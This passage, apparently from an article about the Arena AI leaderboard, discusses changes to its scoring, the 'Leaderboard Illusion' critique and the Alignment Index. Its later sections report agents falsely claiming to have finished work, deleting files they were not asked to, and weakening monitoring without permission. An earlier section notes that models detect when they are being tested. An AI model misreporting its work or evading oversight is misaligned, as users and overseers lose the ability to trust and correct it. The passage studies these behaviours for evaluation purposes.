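The signals for corrections and command-line errors had a flaw that random assignment could not fix. They counted only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and the model affects which sessions those are. A weak model could score better than a strong one if the strong model failed only on the hardest tasks, where recovery is difficult, while the weak one also failed on easy tasks and recovered quickly.

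On 30 September Arena expanded the steerability score from corrections alone to every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. On 12 October it replaced the recovery score with the number of failures per command. It also began using an AI judge to identify failures, because the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty search results as errors. Many models' scores shifted as a result, so their earlier positions had depended partly on how Arena defined an error.

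Arena made a larger update on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. It dropped the signal for non-existent tools because leading models now rarely make that mistake. The main ranking, renamed the Agent Arena Index, averages the remaining four signals with equal weight and draws on more than 10.9 million sessions. Arena also added six narrower indexes, including ones for coding and tool use, alongside the separate Alignment Index it had introduced in October.

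The update also changed the scale. Until then, a strong new model raised the average and lowered every other model's score, even if those models had not changed. Arena now measures scores against a fixed group of established models. Its help page, which Arena updated the same day, still describes the old scale.

The task-completion signal still depends on users' final click on "approve" or "disapprove", and people who give up on a bad agent may leave without clicking either. The random assignment isn't perfect, since Arena may switch to another model during a session if a response is likely to fail. The equal weights are a matter of judgement. A company that wants finished work and never reads the agent's messages has little reason to count praise as heavily as completion, and the narrower indexes may be more useful to it than the main one.

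## Disputes over the leaderboard and his views on measuring AI

Angelopoulos believes that aligning AI with human values depends on measuring how it affects the people who use it. "You can't understand or improve what you can't measure," he told Quinn. He told Frontier Systems that the hardest evidence to get comes after deployment, when people use a model for their own work. When Arena announced its October 2026 funding, it said that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

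Angelopoulos cares more about results than about intelligence. In the Frontier Systems interview, he said he doesn't think much about artificial general intelligence or how to define it. If a shop uses a model to increase sales, he would ideally train the model on the money it brings in. But people's choices are an imperfect guide to their values, because a shop can also sell more by exploiting its customers' weaknesses, and a voter can prefer an answer that is bad for them.

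"People just do not like refusals," Angelopoulos said, and he accepted that this affects the rankings. A model that answers a dangerous request may beat one that declines. Arena blocks some material, such as sexual images of children, but beyond that minimum he thinks users should decide how much safety they want. He suggested rating models from G to R, as films are, and ranking them within each class. That would help people who want to avoid offensive answers, but it would do little to protect other people whom a user wants to harm.

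### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) was the most detailed criticism of the rankings. It covers 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

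"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers were entering many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publishing only the best result. It counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Picking the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a lab enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1400, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 1420. With ten copies it would be about 1415, and with two about 1406.

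Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the bias comes from publishing the higher of two noisy scores.

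LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty, which imply very different standard deviations, about 65 points and 27. LMArena objected that the critics had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. LMArena's estimate is therefore reasonable if the versions' scores differ only by chance.

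The company also argued that fresh votes soon remove the bias. They do reduce it, but more slowly than the company assumed in its new rule. LMArena had been announcing scores for these models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes from before release. It now promised that if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 more votes had come in. If the first 2,000 votes put a model 20 points too high and LMArena pools them with 2,000 unbiased votes, the score is still 10 points too high when the label comes off. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the bias immediately.

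Fresh votes have no such effect when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If voters truly prefer the first, its advantage will last. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing, because it helps labs find their best model. That model may not be the best for other people if their needs differ from those of Arena's voters.

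Meta's Llama 4 showed how misleading this kind of selection can be. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta released for download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. More votes on the experimental version would not have shown users how well the downloadable one performed. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

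### Who gets the data

Developers also see what real users ask in battles involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of all battles, while no model from the start-up Reka ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

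LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because that makes the site better to use. It also accused the critics of undercounting open models, which by its own figures made up 40.9% of the total. But the critics' figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training versions of one on different amounts of it. When they raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result is not evidence about the live leaderboard.

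That objection weakened in October 2026, when Arena (2026) reported that training on 5 million of its votes, together with a set of explicit quality criteria, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on a live leaderboard. The model may really have improved, and the result may not apply to text models. Still, the experiment suggests that a lab with more of Arena's data can climb its rankings.

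Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that Arena is "formally not overfitable" because users keep asking new questions, so a model can't memorise the answers. This rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, but a model can still learn what Arena's voters like without seeing the same question twice. He conceded that reasonable people can disagree about whether Arena uses the right metric, since its users and their tasks may not match someone else's. His solution is to collect enough votes to give separate results for different tasks and groups of users.

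Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without telling their developers. Its official list of retired models included only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removing models can make the scores less reliable, because retired models are never compared directly with newer ones and may share few opponents with them. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

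Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested a model privately before the study's experiments began. Private testing that is open to everyone still favours labs that know about it and have many versions to test.

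### What voters reward

Even if nobody manipulates the rankings, voters may reward the wrong things. Surge AI, a company in the same market as Arena, argues that voters don't check facts and that models climb fastest through long answers, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes preference leaderboards as measuring how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions. It bases this on the evidence about private testing and unequal data, which shows how labs can gain an advantage but not why people vote as they do.

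Arena's main defence is style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and formatting. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If that much extra length is worth an estimated 30 points across all votes, style control reduces A's lead to 20. Arena's sentiment control does the same for cheerful language and emojis.

These corrections can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it includes something important that the shorter one left out, and style control then penalises real quality. A model can also flatter someone by agreeing with their mistake in a neutral tone, which sentiment control will miss. Neither correction helps when a false answer sounds more convincing than a true one.

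Angelopoulos said in the interview that Arena was building a tool to check factual accuracy. In July 2026 the company launched a leaderboard based on both accuracy and votes. Using AI as a judge introduces bias, though. In September Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them.

Some votes may also be dishonest. Angelopoulos co-wrote a 2025 study showing that an attacker could usually work out which model had written an anonymous answer, and so vote for a chosen model whenever it appeared. In a simulation, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the rankings. Defences such as checking that visitors are human, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns make an attack more expensive but can't rule it out.

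### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest funding, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which tracks three kinds of failure in Agent Mode. An agent may do something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files. It may also attribute a statement or fact to the wrong source, or falsely report that it has finished the work.

Arena has an AI judge read the sessions and apply written rubrics that define each failure, instead of relying on votes, with human review as a check. The judge can catch a false claim even if the user believed it and clicked "approve". Arena made its name by letting users decide. Users still supply the tasks, but Arena now decides what counts as bad behaviour.

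The first results covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best performers and said that alignment was improving with each generation. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Agents falsely claimed to have finished in about 10% of all sessions and 48% of sessions that involved debugging code. In the week of Agent Mode use that Arena described in June, debugging made up 8.9% of tasks. If it made up a similar share of these sessions, it accounted for more than 4 of the 10 percentage points, and the rate for all other sessions was about 6%. The rate for debugging may be high because checking that a bug is gone takes much more work than saying it is.

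An independent study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), found much lower rates. The research organisation Transluce had used AI judges to analyse 8,600 real coding sessions from its own work and a public dataset called SWE-chat. In the public data, Zhang found severe cases of "overselling success" in 1.8% of sessions. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%, though some sessions may have had both problems.

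Zhang's figure for overselling is most likely so much lower than Arena's 10% because it counts only severe cases, while Arena's does not appear to have that limit. The type of work can't explain the gap, since all of Zhang's sessions involved coding and Arena found its highest rate in one kind of coding. Nor can Zhang's definition of overselling, which is broad and includes overstating certainty and hiding errors as well as false claims of completion. The two studies also used different judges, models and groups of users, so their figures can't show whether agents became less honest between August and October.

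Arena's data are better for comparing models. Zhang cautions against using the Transluce results for this because each model worked on a different set of tasks, which were not randomly assigned. Agent Mode's random assignment avoids this problem. The ranking could still be unfair if the AI judge is more lenient towards models like itself. Checking a session against a rubric depends less on taste than choosing a favourite answer does, but Arena would need enough human verdicts on each model to detect the bias. It could then use those verdicts to correct the scores with prediction-powered inference.

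The index also covers only part of what people usually mean by alignment. An agent that does exactly what a malicious user asks commits none of the three failures. Rare disasters are also likely to go undetected. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 for each of the 27 models, so a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions would have about a 3% chance of appearing in a given model's sessions.

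### Ranking paying customers

Some of the labs that Arena ranks also pay it to evaluate their models. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the investment research firm Sacra, warns that even the appearance of favouritism could damage the business. Angelopoulos argues that this risk is a reason to trust Arena. "If we're not neutral, then nobody will believe us," he told Frontier Systems, adding that the company would then be worthless. He compares Arena to a referee and says it does best when many labs are competing.

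He also answers criticism by pointing to Arena's openness. Arena evaluates public models for free, and he told Quinn that anyone can see how it calculates the leaderboard. In April 2026, Arena published the full history of its leaderboards.

Arena's openness makes crude cheating harder. If Arena added points to a customer's score, outsiders could find the discrepancy by running its public ranking code on the votes it has released. But they can't run it on votes Arena keeps private or see the results of private tests. To count the private models in 2025, Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of battles from the site themselves.

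Fees from the paid service cannot explain the inequalities reported in the paper, because LMArena launched that service about five months after the paper came out. But large labs were valuable to the platform even before they were paying customers, because their unreleased models attract visitors. Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that tens of millions of people came to the site to try a Google image model entered under the code name Nano Banana. LMArena's dependence on large labs for visitors gives it a reason to keep them happy, whether or not they pay.

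Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently, including those from private tests. LMArena replied that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Secrecy helps labs hide unreleased models from competitors, but it also prevents the public from knowing how many versions a lab tried before announcing the best one.
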